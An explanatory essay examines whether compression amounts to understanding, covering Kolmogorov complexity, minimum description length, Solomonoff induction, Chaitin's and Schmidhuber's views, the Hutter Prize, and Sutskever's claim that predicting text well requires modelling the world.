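# Whether Compression Constitutes Understanding

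## Code length, prediction and the kinds of understanding

The view that understanding is compression holds that a person or machine understands something when it has a description much shorter than the thing described. The view grew out of algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. Chaitin summarized it as "comprehension is compression". Builders of large language models have since adopted it, because training a network to predict the next word of a text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress the text. Philosophers who write about understanding have mostly discussed other abilities, such as grasping connections, giving explanations and coping with new cases.

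The favourite example is Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares him with a clever stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand, making it much shorter without teaching anyone anything about the planets. Kepler may simply have compressed the data more, or he may have done something that compression doesn't measure. We need a precise meaning of "shorter" to decide which, so the definitions come first.

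### Description length and the shortest program

A description length, or code length, is the number of bits it takes to specify some data exactly under a stated code. Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that anyone who has already seen a string can invent a code that writes it as the single digit 1, so sender and receiver must agree on the code before the data arrive. Because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, any code they choose will shorten fewer than one string in a million by more than 20 bits.

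Strings that can be compressed have some regularity. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly contains the whole sequence. The third has about four 0s for every 1 and no other order, but even this weak statistical pattern allows it to be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits.

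Kolmogorov complexity takes this idea to its limit. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string on a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program). The first million digits of π look random, but their Kolmogorov complexity is very low because a short program generates them.

The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose one person measures it in Java and another in LISP. Adding a Java compiler written in LISP to the front of the shortest Java program gives a LISP program for the same string. The two measurements can therefore differ by at most the length of a compiler, which is the same for every string. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones it can outweigh everything else. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) therefore say in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that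 merely stating the complexity of one particular string isn't very meaningful.

A worse problem is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Grünwald and Vitányi give a short proof. If such a program existed, a slightly longer one could search all strings in order and print the first with a complexity of at least a million bits. This searching program would consist of a fixed routine, say 10,000 bits long, plus the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to write down. It would then be a 10,040-bit description of a string that has no description under a million bits, which is impossible. People can run an ordinary compressor such as gzip and treat the length of its output as an upper bound, but they have no general way of telling how far below it the true figure lies.

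### A model plus what it leaves over

A two-part code describes data by first stating a model and then stating the data with the model's help. Its length is

L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the cost of the model and L(D|M) the cost of whatever the model fails to predict. Grünwald's example is a table of heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. One can list the times outright. Or one can state the quadratic formula that Newton's law supplies, and then only the small deviations from it. A curve with enough coefficients will pass through every point and leave no deviations at all, but the coefficients use up the saving. A straight line costs little to state and misses badly. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on, says to pick the model with the smallest total.

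Grünwald and Vitányi call the first part the meaningful information in the data and the second part the accidental information. For astronomical observations, the law of gravity and the parameter settings go into the first part and the measurement errors go into the second. This is probably the closest the mathematics comes to a definition of what someone who understood the data would know.

The weak spot is L(M), because it depends on the code used for models, and a model that is short in one code may be long in another. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the code for a neural network's weights determines which networks count as simple. It therefore in effect determines the inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when limited data leave several open. The paper also proves that some two-part codes are as good as any other up to an additive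 constant, but this guarantee, like the one for Kolmogorov complexity, is weak when data are scarce.

### Log loss as code length

A predictor assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, given the symbols that came before. Its log loss on a symbol is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. With base 2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit and an outcome with probability 1/4 has a loss of two. These losses exactly match codeword lengths because high probabilities and short codewords are limited in the same way. At most four outcomes can have a probability of 1/4 or more, and there are only four two-bit codewords.

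Take a predictor that gives probability 0.9 to its guess for each of 1,000 binary symbols and is right 900 times. Each correct guess costs −log₂ 0.9, about 0.152 bits, and each miss costs −log₂ 0.1, about 3.322 bits. The total is

900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 ≈ 137 + 332 = 469 bits.

If stating the predictor itself takes 50 bits, the two-part code comes to 519 bits, against 1,000 for the raw data.

Most of the code length comes from the 100 misses, so confidence matters as well as accuracy. A predictor that made the same guesses but gave each of them probability 0.99 would need 677 bits. The size of the model matters too. If the original predictor took 600 bits to state, the total would be 1,069 bits and there would be no compression, although the predictions would be just as good. Over a million symbols of the same kind, those 600 bits would be negligible.

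Arithmetic coding is the method that turns such probabilities into an actual file. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices as wide as the predicted probabilities, keeps the slice for the symbol that occurs, divides that slice again for the next symbol, and finally sends a short binary number lying inside the last slice; the receiver runs the same predictor and retraces the cuts. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, note that the file comes out within a couple of bits of the total log loss. They also note that log loss is exactly what language models are trained to reduce. (The conversion runs the other way as well, from compressor to predictor, within limits.)

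Whether a language model counts as a good compressor depends heavily on whether and how the model's own size is included. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. With the parameters added at two bytes each, the total was 1,408.9%, about fourteen times the original. Prequential coding is a more lenient way to account for the model. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the untrained network's poor predictions, both sides train on that batch, the sender encodes the next batch with the improved network, and so on. The sender never transmits the parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats the extra bits, beyond what the fully trained network would have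 needed, as the model's share of the code length. By this measure, even a huge network can add few bits if it learns fast.

### Other things that go by the name of compression

All the compression described above is lossless, meaning that the receiver gets the data back exactly. Engineers also talk about compressing a model, which means making the model itself smaller. *Radio* (2025) describes a way of storing a language model's weights at lower precision, so that it fits on devices with limited resources. This lowers L(M) but may well raise L(D|M), and shrinking a model in this way is no reason to think it understands more.

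Lossy compression permanently discards part of the data. MP3 files drop frequencies that people generally can't hear. Grünwald and Vitányi imagine sending a picture of rain by transmitting only the fact that it shows rain and letting the receiver place the drops at random. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a language model is lossy compression, in which the network keeps what helps it predict the text that follows and loses the rest.

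This is compatible with the lossless picture, because the model in a two-part code is a lossy summary of the data once the second part is discarded. But lossless compression is judged by code length alone, while a summary is good or bad only for some purpose, so someone has to decide which losses matter. The claims about understanding are mostly about lossless compression, since that is what Kolmogorov complexity measures.

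### What there is to understand

"Understanding" covers at least as much ground. Consider the sentence "The house burned down because the wiring was faulty."

A competent speaker of English understands the sentence, but Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues argue in *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) that even this understanding comes in degrees. In their proposal, shallow understanding covers the words, how they fit together and how people generally use them. Deep understanding builds a model of the situation described, here cables in a wall and heat spreading from them, and draws on parts of the brain outside the language system. Part of their evidence is that the brain's language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about Sally walking her dog in the park. They compare shallow understanding to that of early text-only models such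 as GPT-2.

An electrician who knows no English can still understand a subject matter such as domestic wiring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports wide agreement that understanding a subject matter involves grasping how things connect or depend on one another, and several philosophers add that it brings abilities that a list of facts does not. For example, mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others.

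Another kind of understanding is knowing why a particular event happened, such as a house fire. Sometimes this is easy, as when a tumble-dryer won't start because nobody plugged it in. But hearing the cause isn't always enough. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. That person now knows why the tides rise and fall, but will still want to ask how the moon's gravity produces them.

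Feeling that one understands something is a poor guide to whether one does. Psychologists find that people are often wrongly confident that they know how pedalling drives a bicycle.

Code length applies more easily to some of these cases than to others. A language has an enormous amount of text to compress, and a subject matter usually has records of some kind, but a single fire provides almost no data. Any saving has to come from a model that also covers other fires, so a compression account of understanding why something happened has to explain it in terms of understanding the subject.

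### Three claims, and what would refute them

According to the identity claim, understanding a thing is the same state as having a compressed description of it. One clear case of either without the other would refute the claim. The stenographer looks like such a case, although a defender can answer that shorthand is a small compression and reflects a correspondingly small understanding, of Brahe's notation. The claim can also be false without a counterexample. Queloz and Beckmann think that understanding regularly brings compression, yet they reject the identity. On their account, understanding consists of a mental model of how the parts of the domain are related, and this model makes the compression possible.

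The weaker, sufficiency claim is that compressing data well enough guarantees understanding of what produced them. Refuting it takes a system that compresses extremely well without understanding the source, so a case of understanding without compression is not a counterexample. The stenographer is not one either, because shorthand leaves all of Kepler's regularities in the catalogue unused, and nor is a program that makes .zip files. The claim needs a stated threshold for "well enough" before anyone can test it. Without one, a defender can answer every counterexample by asking for more compression, which makes the claim irrefutable. The obvious threshold is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, but nobody can in general confirm that a system has reached it.

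The evidential claim is only that good compression is a fallible sign of understanding. No single case can refute it, just as one healthy smoker doesn't refute the link between smoking and disease. Evidence against it would have to show that, across the systems in question, better compressors are no more likely to understand, or that the association disappears after controlling for another factor, such as how much of the data a system has memorised. Identity implies sufficiency, and sufficiency implies that compression past the threshold is evidence of understanding. Refuting the evidential claim would therefore refute the other two, but refuting identity would not refute either of the weaker claims.

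Testing the evidential claim requires a way to check for understanding other than code length. Queloz and Beckmann list several signs of understanding that people already use, including explaining the principle behind a thing, answering what-if questions, and making errors that follow a pattern. They also list accurate prediction of new data, but this is less useful here because code length already measures prediction. A test that relied on prediction alone would make the evidential claim true by construction.

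## The claim in algorithmic information theory: comprehension is compression

The best-known version of the identity claim is Gregory Chaitin's, which he traces to a passage in Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686). Leibniz imagines someone jotting down points at random on paper. He argues that some line following a fixed rule will always pass through all the points in the order they were made. Even a chaotic world therefore follows some rule. To count as lawful, a world must follow a simple one, because whatever obeys an extremely complex rule "passes for irregular".

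In *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, Chaitin says he found the passage through the mathematician Hermann Weyl. Weyl concluded in 1932 that calling nature lawful is empty unless one adds that its laws are mathematically simple. He also saw a problem with this, since people keep changing their minds about which functions count as simple. Chaitin addresses the problem by measuring simplicity in bits.

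### A theory as a program

On Chaitin's model of science, a theory is a computer program and the observations are its output. Both are strings of bits, so anyone can compare their lengths. Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity*, draws the relation like this:

theory → computer → observations

Scientists hold the data fixed and try to make the theory as short as they can. A theory as long as its data is worthless, because any string can be produced by a program that consists of "print" followed by the string. A million random digits have no shorter theory, and Chaitin calls such data incomprehensible. For other data, comprehension comes in degrees. Chaitin writes in *The Limits of Reason* that "the simpler the theory, the better you understand something." He extends the model to mathematics, where a few axioms serve as the theory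 and the theorems serve as the observations.

If comprehension is compression, people can almost never know that they have understood something as well as possible. Chaitin calls a program elegant if no shorter program in the same language has the same output. He showed that a set of axioms that takes N bits to state can't be used to prove that any program much longer than N bits is elegant. The proof works like the one that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, except that the short routine searches through theorems instead of strings. Physicists who found the shortest possible theory of everything could therefore never be sure that a shorter one didn't exist.

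Arthur (2021), in *Leibniz as a precursor to Chaitin's Algorithmic Information Theory*, critically examines three ideas that Leibniz supposedly anticipated: the computer program, a measure of complexity in terms of information, and irreducibility, the property of facts that follow from nothing simpler than themselves. Chaitin himself says his theory had to supply the precise definition of complexity. Irreducibility fits poorly with Leibniz's view that everything true is true for a reason, since Chaitin describes irreducible facts as true for no reason.

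In the lines Chaitin quotes, Leibniz explains when a world counts as lawful, but he does not say there what it is for a person to understand it. Chaitin adds that step when he writes that simplicity reflects "what we mean by understanding". He allows that the emphasis on simplicity may reveal more about the human mind than about the universe. His slogan is thus partly a claim about what the word "understanding" means, so cases in which people would or wouldn't use the word can count against it.

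### Why a short description should predict

A short summary of old data is of little use if it fails on new data. Ray Solomonoff argued that it should succeed. He arrived at the same model of science independently, as Chaitin (2015) acknowledges in *An Algorithmic God*, but he wanted to make predictions, while Chaitin mostly wanted to study the limits of mathematical proof.

Imagine feeding a universal computer the results of coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of length l is 2^−l. The chance that the computer's output begins with the string x is therefore

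M(x) = the sum of 2^−l(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

To avoid double counting, each p stops at the point where it has produced x. Solomonoff's probability for a given next symbol is M of the string with that symbol appended, divided by M of the string so far. Every program that has reproduced the data so far contributes to the prediction, and short programs have far more weight than long ones. If a 20-bit program and a 40-bit program both fit the data, the 20-bit program has 2^20 times the weight, or about a million times.

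Now suppose that the data come from a source μ, a rule for assigning probabilities that some program can calculate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that Solomonoff's sum is equivalent to a weighted mixture of possible sources, and μ is one of them. Give μ a weight of 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The mixture as a whole can't assign any string a lower probability than this one ingredient contributes, so

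M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x), up to a constant factor.

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns probabilities into code lengths. On any data, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most about K(μ) bits more than a predictor given the source from the start. K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of the source, so this bound does not grow with the amount of data.

A limit on prediction errors follows, because the expected squared error at each step is no larger than the expected extra log loss at that step (measured with natural logarithms). The version in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is

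total expected squared error < K(μ) ln 2 + a constant.

For a source that takes 1,000 bits to specify, the first term is about 693, however long the data are. Because the total error over an endless sequence is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. Solomonoff published this result fourteen years after his original proposal, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The result is the best mathematical reason to link compression with knowledge of a source, and Ilya Sutskever and the founder of the Hutter Prize rely on the same link in their case for language models.

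Sterkenburg doubts, however, that simplicity explains the convergence. The derivation needs only that the true source has some weight above zero. If that weight is w, however it was assigned, the extra log loss is at most −log w, and convergence follows. A defender can reply that the weights of infinitely many sources can't add up to more than one, so almost all sources must get tiny weights and some order of preference is unavoidable. But that doesn't show that the order has to be program length on a natural-looking machine. Grünwald and Vitányi defend the preference for short descriptions only as a strategy, saying that with few data it is wise to start with simple models even if the truth is complex.

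No real machine can have Solomonoff's guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which every symbol is one the predictor had given a probability of a half or less. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and choosing such a symbol at each step, yet the predictor never learns it. The theorem therefore describes an ideal that any actual learner will fall short of on some perfectly regular data.

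### Insight as progress in compression

Chaitin's claim is about having a short description, whereas the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber is more interested in finding one. His *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) compares an agent that sits in the dark with one that watches a screen of white noise. The darkness is extremely compressible and the noise isn't compressible at all, but both are boring because neither agent can get any better at compressing what it sees. On his account, data are interesting while the observer is still learning to compress them.

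He turns this into a reward for artificial agents. The agent stores its whole history of observations and keeps trying to improve its compressor. Whenever it succeeds, it runs the old and new compressors on the same history, and the reward is the number of bits saved. An agent that cut a 1,000-bit history to 519 bits would earn 481. He calls an unusually large saving a "discovery". Newton's law of gravity was one because it let a short piece of code cover a great many observations of falling objects. Einstein's general relativity saved further bits by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions.

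Schmidhuber also describes how compression might produce something like concepts. The sun comes up every day, so a compressor saves space by forming a reusable internal code for daylight instead of storing the raw images each time. He defines progress relative to the observer's current compressor and computing power, so his theory is more realistic about people than one that refers only to the shortest possible program.

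Progress, though, can't be what understanding itself consists of. A physicist who has known Newton's law for thirty years no longer makes progress on falling apples but still understands them. Schmidhuber's theory is better read as an account of how understanding grows and why that feels rewarding. It also faces the problem of the stenographer, whose shorthand saves bits too.

### The choice of machine

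Suppose someone builds a computer that prints Brahe's catalogue whenever its input begins with a 0. If the input begins with a 1, it runs the rest as an ordinary program. This computer can still run every program, but each one is one bit longer. On this machine the catalogue has a complexity of one bit, and a program that used Kepler's laws to produce it would be longer.

Chaitin concedes that it is "debatable" whether the choice of computer matters little. The usual defence is that the results from two machines can differ only by a constant. Sterkenburg points out that the difference per symbol shrinks to nothing if the machines are fixed first and the data then grow without limit, but that the difference can be arbitrarily large if someone picks the machines after the data are fixed. Brahe's catalogue is a case of the second kind. Chaitin's later essay *Conceptual Complexity and Algorithmic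 Information* proposes fixing one maximally concise language as the standard for everything. This doesn't exclude the rigged computer, because it is within one bit of being as concise as the best computers.

More data do help, because the built-in catalogue is useless for next year's observations. Even on the rigged machine, Kepler's laws soon save more bits than they take to state. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) accepts that Solomonoff predictors based on different machines converge, in a suitable sense, as data accumulate. But those predictors are uncomputable, and their computable approximations don't always converge, so a defender apparently can't have both eventual agreement between machines and a predictor that somebody can run.

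Perhaps the most natural reply is to treat the machine as a person's background knowledge. A page of algebra is a short description of planetary motion for someone who knows algebra. The rigged computer then corresponds to a person who has memorised the catalogue, and the one-bit program looks short only because nobody has counted that person's memory. This seems right, but it means that understanding is compression relative to a person. Anyone who wants to count the memory as well must choose a code for its contents, just as they had to choose a machine.

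### Structure and accident

Chaitin requires a theory to reproduce its data exactly, and accepts that this rules out statistical theories. The shortest program for Brahe's catalogue must then reproduce every instrument error in it, and the program's length doesn't distinguish the part that encodes errors from the part that encodes laws. Someone who memorized 10,000 coin flips would very likely have close to the shortest possible description of them, but it would be odd to say that this person understood them unusually well.

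Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a repair in the 1970s. It uses a two-part code in which the model is a set S that contains the string x, and the second part gives the position of x in a list of the set's members. That position takes log |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The Kolmogorov structure function shows how small this second cost can get when the model may use at most α bits:

h(α) = the smallest log |S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

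Suppose a sequence of 10,000 symbols has exactly 2,000 ones in no particular order. Ignoring small overheads, the encoding lengths in bits are roughly as follows.

| Set that contains the sequence | Stating the set | Finding the sequence in it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences of 10,000 symbols | 14 | 10,000 | 10,014 |
| Those with exactly 2,000 ones | 28 | 7,213 | 7,241 |
| Those that also share its first 1,000 symbols | 750 | 6,490 | 7,240 |
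| The sequence alone | 7,240 | 0 | 7,240 |

The 14 bits that specify the number of ones save nearly 2,800 bits. After that, each bit added to the model saves only one bit elsewhere, because it just copies part of the sequence. The structure in the data is the shortest model that minimizes the total length, known as the algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic. Here that model is the set in the second row, and anything in the data that it doesn't capture is accidental.

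This separates Kepler's laws from Brahe's errors, at least in principle, but it also changes the claim. The last three rows have practically the same total, so someone who memorises the sequence compresses it just as well as someone who notices the proportion of ones. The two differ in where they draw the line between model and remainder. On the repaired view, understanding consists in having the right model, and a short total description isn't enough.

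Grünwald and Vitányi report a proof that for some strings, the smallest adequate model is essentially the string itself. Even the repaired definition therefore counts these strings as nearly all structure, although they contain no simple regularity. The structure function is also defined in terms of K, so people can't in general compute it to find where the structure in their data ends.

### Running time

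Chaitin ignores how long a program takes to run. He admits the time may be "totally astronomical" but calls it a mistake to include it, because doing so "destroys" his theory. His philosophical reason is that simple laws can have remote consequences. If the laws of physics are short, the world may look complicated because deducing it from them takes many steps. He wants to measure the complexity of the ideas, not the effort of working them out.

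This separation of description length from computation time is hard to accept in an account of understanding. Somebody who has the equations of fundamental physics and the initial state of the atmosphere may have a very short description of next week's weather, but needs more than a week to compute the weather from it. Meteorologists with cruder and bulkier models can explain why it is likely to rain. Zenil (2019), in *Compression is Comprehension, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Digital Computation*, endorses Chaitin's slogan but adds that scientists expect a model to produce its result before the phenomenon does.

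One remedy is Schmidhuber's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so halving the time offsets one extra bit of length. Lower scores are better. Suppose one program has 1,000 bits and needs 2^60 steps, which is about 36 years at a billion steps per second. It scores 1,060. A second program with 1,040 bits that finishes in 2^10 steps, about a millionth of a second, scores 1,050. If the second program were 20 bits longer, however, it would score 1,070, and the first program would rank higher for being 60 bits shorter, despite taking 36 years. Schmidhuber recommends the formula for its theoretical efficiency in the long run, but it doesn't specify how quickly a person has to be able to answer a question to count as understanding the subject.

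### What the owner of a π program understands

The digits of π avoid most of these difficulties. They contain no measurement errors, a short program generates them on any ordinary machine, and there are fast methods for computing them. An ideal compressor can also predict them easily. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that on a sequence with no randomness, Solomonoff's predictor makes a number of errors on the order of the sequence's complexity. It therefore makes a modest number of errors on π and predicts essentially perfectly after that.

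Imagine two people who own the same program, which uses the series

π = 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …).

Suppose two people have the same program, which uses a series to compute the digits of π. One is a mathematician who can prove that the series gives the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. The other copied the program from a website, has never heard of π, and knows only that the program prints digits. Their descriptions of the digits are exactly the same length and they make the same predictions, but the mathematician understands something that the copyist doesn't.

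Nothing in the code refers to circles. Grünwald and Vitányi recall a workshop where several participants similarly objected that algorithmic information lacks "aboutness", since the digits of π don't describe any state of the world. They reply that the word "information" can still fit. For example, a random number x supplies nearly everything needed to write down 3x, although neither number refers to anything in the world. That is a fair defence of the word "information", but people who say they understand π usually mean they know that it is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter.

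A defender of the identity claim can answer that the mathematician has compressed more. The same few ideas that give the digits also cover the areas of circles, the behaviour of sines and cosines, and much else, while the copyist has compressed only the digits. Queloz and Beckmann make a related point when they write that compression "alone underdetermines what is understood". On this reply, the copyist understands the sequence of digits and the mathematician understands a good deal of geometry, so each understands exactly what they can compress. But then nobody can judge how much someone understands from one successful compression without asking what else the same description covers.

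But even with a wider set of data, someone can have a short description without understanding it. Chaitin mentions that Stephen Wolfram printed essentially all the axioms of traditional mathematics on two pages. A program that derived every theorem from them would be somewhat longer, but still tiny compared with its output. If the copyist is also given that program, they have a compressed description of a vast body of mathematics, including the mathematics of circles, but still can't say why the series for π works.

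If having a compressed description only means having the bits, the copyist is a counterexample to the identity claim. A defender can reply that it also means being able to use them, by finding the theorem that bears on a question and following the steps that lead to it. This requirement is reasonable, and the claim may be true with it added, but it isn't a requirement about length, so understanding would then depend in large part on an ability. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld makes that ability an explicit part of his version.

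## The claim made for language models: predicting text well requires modelling the world

A language model has to apply what it has learned to every word it predicts, so it doesn't have the problem of someone who owns a compressed description but can't use it. Queloz and Beckmann quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying in 2023 that "predicting the next token well means you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) His argument can be laid out in four premises.

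1. Text is a projection of the world, because what people write depends on how things are.
2. The cheapest code for a large enough body of text therefore includes the rules that govern what the text describes.
3. Training a network for low log loss brings it closer to that code.
4. Whoever has that code, and can use it to predict, understands what the text describes.

If all four are true, a good enough predictor of text understands the world, which is the sufficiency claim applied to language models.

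Sutskever illustrates this with a detective story. On the last pages the detective is about to name the murderer, and the model has to predict the name. To do better than a guess based on the conventions of the genre, the model needs some grasp of the clues, the lies and the motives.

### Compression as a test of intelligence

The idea is older than large language models. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose a machine knew how probable every possible human conversation was. It could then calculate the probability that a person would give answer A to question Q:

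P(A|Q) = P(Q followed by A) / P(Q)

A machine that knew how probable each reply is in human conversation would pass the Turing test by choosing its answers with those probabilities. The same probabilities would let it compress conversations optimally. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how small they can make a gigabyte of Wikipedia. A program must tell likely strings such as "recognize speech" from unlikely ones such as "reckon eyes peach" to do well.

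The AI researcher Marcus Hutter has paid people to compress Wikipedia since 2006. His Hutter Prize now uses enwik9, the same one-gigabyte file that Mahoney uses. The size of the programs counts towards the total, so entrants gain nothing by storing the text in the decompressor. The programs may use up to 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours on the test machine, but no graphics processors or outside data. Each 1% improvement on the record earns 1% of a nominal €500,000, and smaller improvements earn nothing.

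In April 2026 the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page gave the record as 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. Contestants have since prepared new entries, including *cmix-obias*. Programs can do better without the prize's limits. Using a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, *tufazip* (He, 2026) reached 105,388,353 bytes. According to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026), *tufazip* needs two powerful graphics processors and about a week, and a dozen programs combining several methods have beaten its result.

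The prize's organizers think the contest measures more than file sizes. Bowery (2023), in *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!*, calls it "knowledge comprehension" and quotes Chaitin's slogan. The contest's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, defends this view using a passage about the web formats HTML and XML with twelve words removed. A reader who knows no English can fill in a couple of them by matching patterns. An English speaker can also supply "represented" and "two", and an expert on such formats can supply "attribute values". A writer can therefore leave out more words without losing anything when readers understand more.

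The example is convincing, but it shows only that understanding helps with compression. Sutskever needs the converse, that nothing except understanding would compress the text as well. *Understanding Is Compression* (2024), by Ziguang Li, Ming Li and colleagues, leaves a similar gap. It asserts that all understanding is compression, and that the better a large model understands data, the better it compresses them. Its evidence is that large models can beat standard compressors, but a compression ratio doesn't show whether understanding produced it.

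### What text is a projection of

A projection, like a shadow, loses information, so different objects can cast the same shadow. Many shadows of one object, taken from different angles, narrow down its shape. A large body of text is a bit like a collection of such shadows, because thousands of people have described the same cities, storms and illnesses for different purposes, and their descriptions have to fit together in many ways.

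Text also contains evidence of things its writers never meant to describe. The Hutter Prize's organizers give the example of typing errors that swap y and z, which are more common among people from countries where those keys are in each other's place. A compressor that learned which kinds of article contain more of these errors could save bits, and it would have learned a fact about keyboards from text that never mentions them.

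But the immediate cause of a sentence is the person who wrote it. If most people who write about a topic repeat a myth, a model has to predict the myth to compress their writing as much as possible. The same goes for fiction, flattery and propaganda. So a model of text most directly captures what people write in various circumstances.

Sutskever can reply that people's writing depends on the world they live in, so a model that predicts it well has to capture much of that world. Predicting the entries in a harbourmaster's log, for example, would require knowing about tides. The argument seems right where writers respond closely to the facts, as in logs, instructions and reports of experiments. It is much less convincing where writers mainly copy one another, because a model can predict their text by learning what they copy.

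### A rule has to save more than it costs

The cheapest code doesn't include every rule that is true of the world. If a rule takes c bits to state and saves s bits on each of the n occasions when it applies, adding it shortens the total only if

n × s > c.

If it took 60 bits to state that death cap mushrooms are deadly, and knowing this saved 5 bits whenever a text said what happened to someone who ate one, ten such mentions would save only 50 bits, so the shortest code would leave the fact out. A rule about formatting, such as the pair of square brackets that closes a link on Wikipedia, would save 2.5 million bits if it saved just half a bit at each of five million links. The number of bits a rule saves depends on how often it helps and by how much, regardless of whether a mistake could kill someone.

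This is why the argument requires a "large enough" body of text. In a collection a thousand times larger, with 10,000 mentions, the fact about death caps would save 50,000 bits, far more than it takes to store. But the saving would be no larger a share of the total, which matters because no real model reaches the shortest possible code. He's compressed file comes to about 843 million bits. Dropping 10,000 separate facts that each saved a net 80 bits would enlarge it by 800,000 bits, less than 0.1%. Adding 100,000 such facts to the record-holding program would save one megabyte, still too little for the smallest award.

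The detective story has the same problem. With eight equally likely suspects, encoding the murderer's name takes 3 bits for a reader who has understood nothing and almost none for one who has solved the case. At the rate He achieved on Wikipedia, a novel of 500,000 characters would take about 420,000 bits, so solving the murder would shorten the code by less than 0.001%. The word Sutskever picked shows understanding particularly well, but it contributes almost nothing to the score that training improves.

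A model that can work out who is lying and who knows what will need fewer bits to encode most scenes of most novels, as well as court reports and private letters. It has to learn this ability only once to use it in all of them. Likewise, a general rule about poisons may be worth learning because it covers many species, even if a separate rule for each species would not be. The pressure to save bits thus favours broad rules over isolated facts, which is roughly what one would hope for from a learner that understands. It works worst for rare exceptions to broad rules, such as a common drug that is dangerous to people with an unusual condition.

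The winning programs in the Hutter Prize give some idea of where the savings come from. Orav and Knoll's notes on *fx2-cmix*, the record-holding program, list some language processing among the main changes, but also a new way of transforming Wikipedia's markup and a different order for the articles. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether such programs are learning syntax, meaning or "just formatting", and suspects that recent ones fit the prize's test file too closely. The rules allow that, since an entry need not work on any other file. Hutter expects the large gains to come from programs that discover the rules of language for themselves, which should also compress other text. The transformer by He is closer to this, though its ranking still depends on a single file.

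### Conditional complexity and Sutskever's talk

Sutskever gave a more theoretical defence in *An Observation on Generalization*, a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023. He wanted to explain why training on unlabelled data helps with tasks that nobody specified during training. A language model is trained to predict text, but its users may want it to translate or answer questions, and it isn't obvious why getting better at prediction should make it better at those tasks.

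The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y, the data for some later task, when given X, the training text. That program must exploit whatever regularities in X help to compress Y. Sutskever says that someone who used it would have no regret, because they would know they had got all the benefit they could from X.

Searching for a program that takes an entire training set as input is impractical. But it is also unnecessary, because

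K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X), up to a comparatively small term.

For example, suppose X alone compresses to 1,000 bits, Y alone to 400, and the two together to 1,150. Then Y needs only 150 bits given X, so the regularities they share save 250. An ideal compressor finds these savings when it compresses everything together, even if nobody tells it which part is the task. Sutskever treats a large neural network as a practical approximation to this compressor. The network can carry out many computations, and training searches among them for ones that lower the loss.

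This explains well how learning from text could transfer to other tasks, but it leaves gaps in the argument about understanding. If X doesn't contain what Y requires, the ideal compressor can't supply it. And if Y is tiny compared with X, a real compressor can come very close to K(X,Y) while doing badly on Y, just as it can compress a novel well without identifying the murderer.

The usual training loss also omits L(M), the description length of the model, so a network can lower its loss by memorizing. He's program starts from a small trained network, which has to be included in the final file. The network takes up 4.33 MB, so including it is worthwhile only if it saves more than that elsewhere. The program learns everything else as it goes through the text, by the prequential method, so memorizing a passage helps only if something like it comes up again.

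### Predictors and order-preserving compressors

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, whereas a language model has to produce its next prediction quickly. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) work out how compression and prediction are linked when both have to be efficient.

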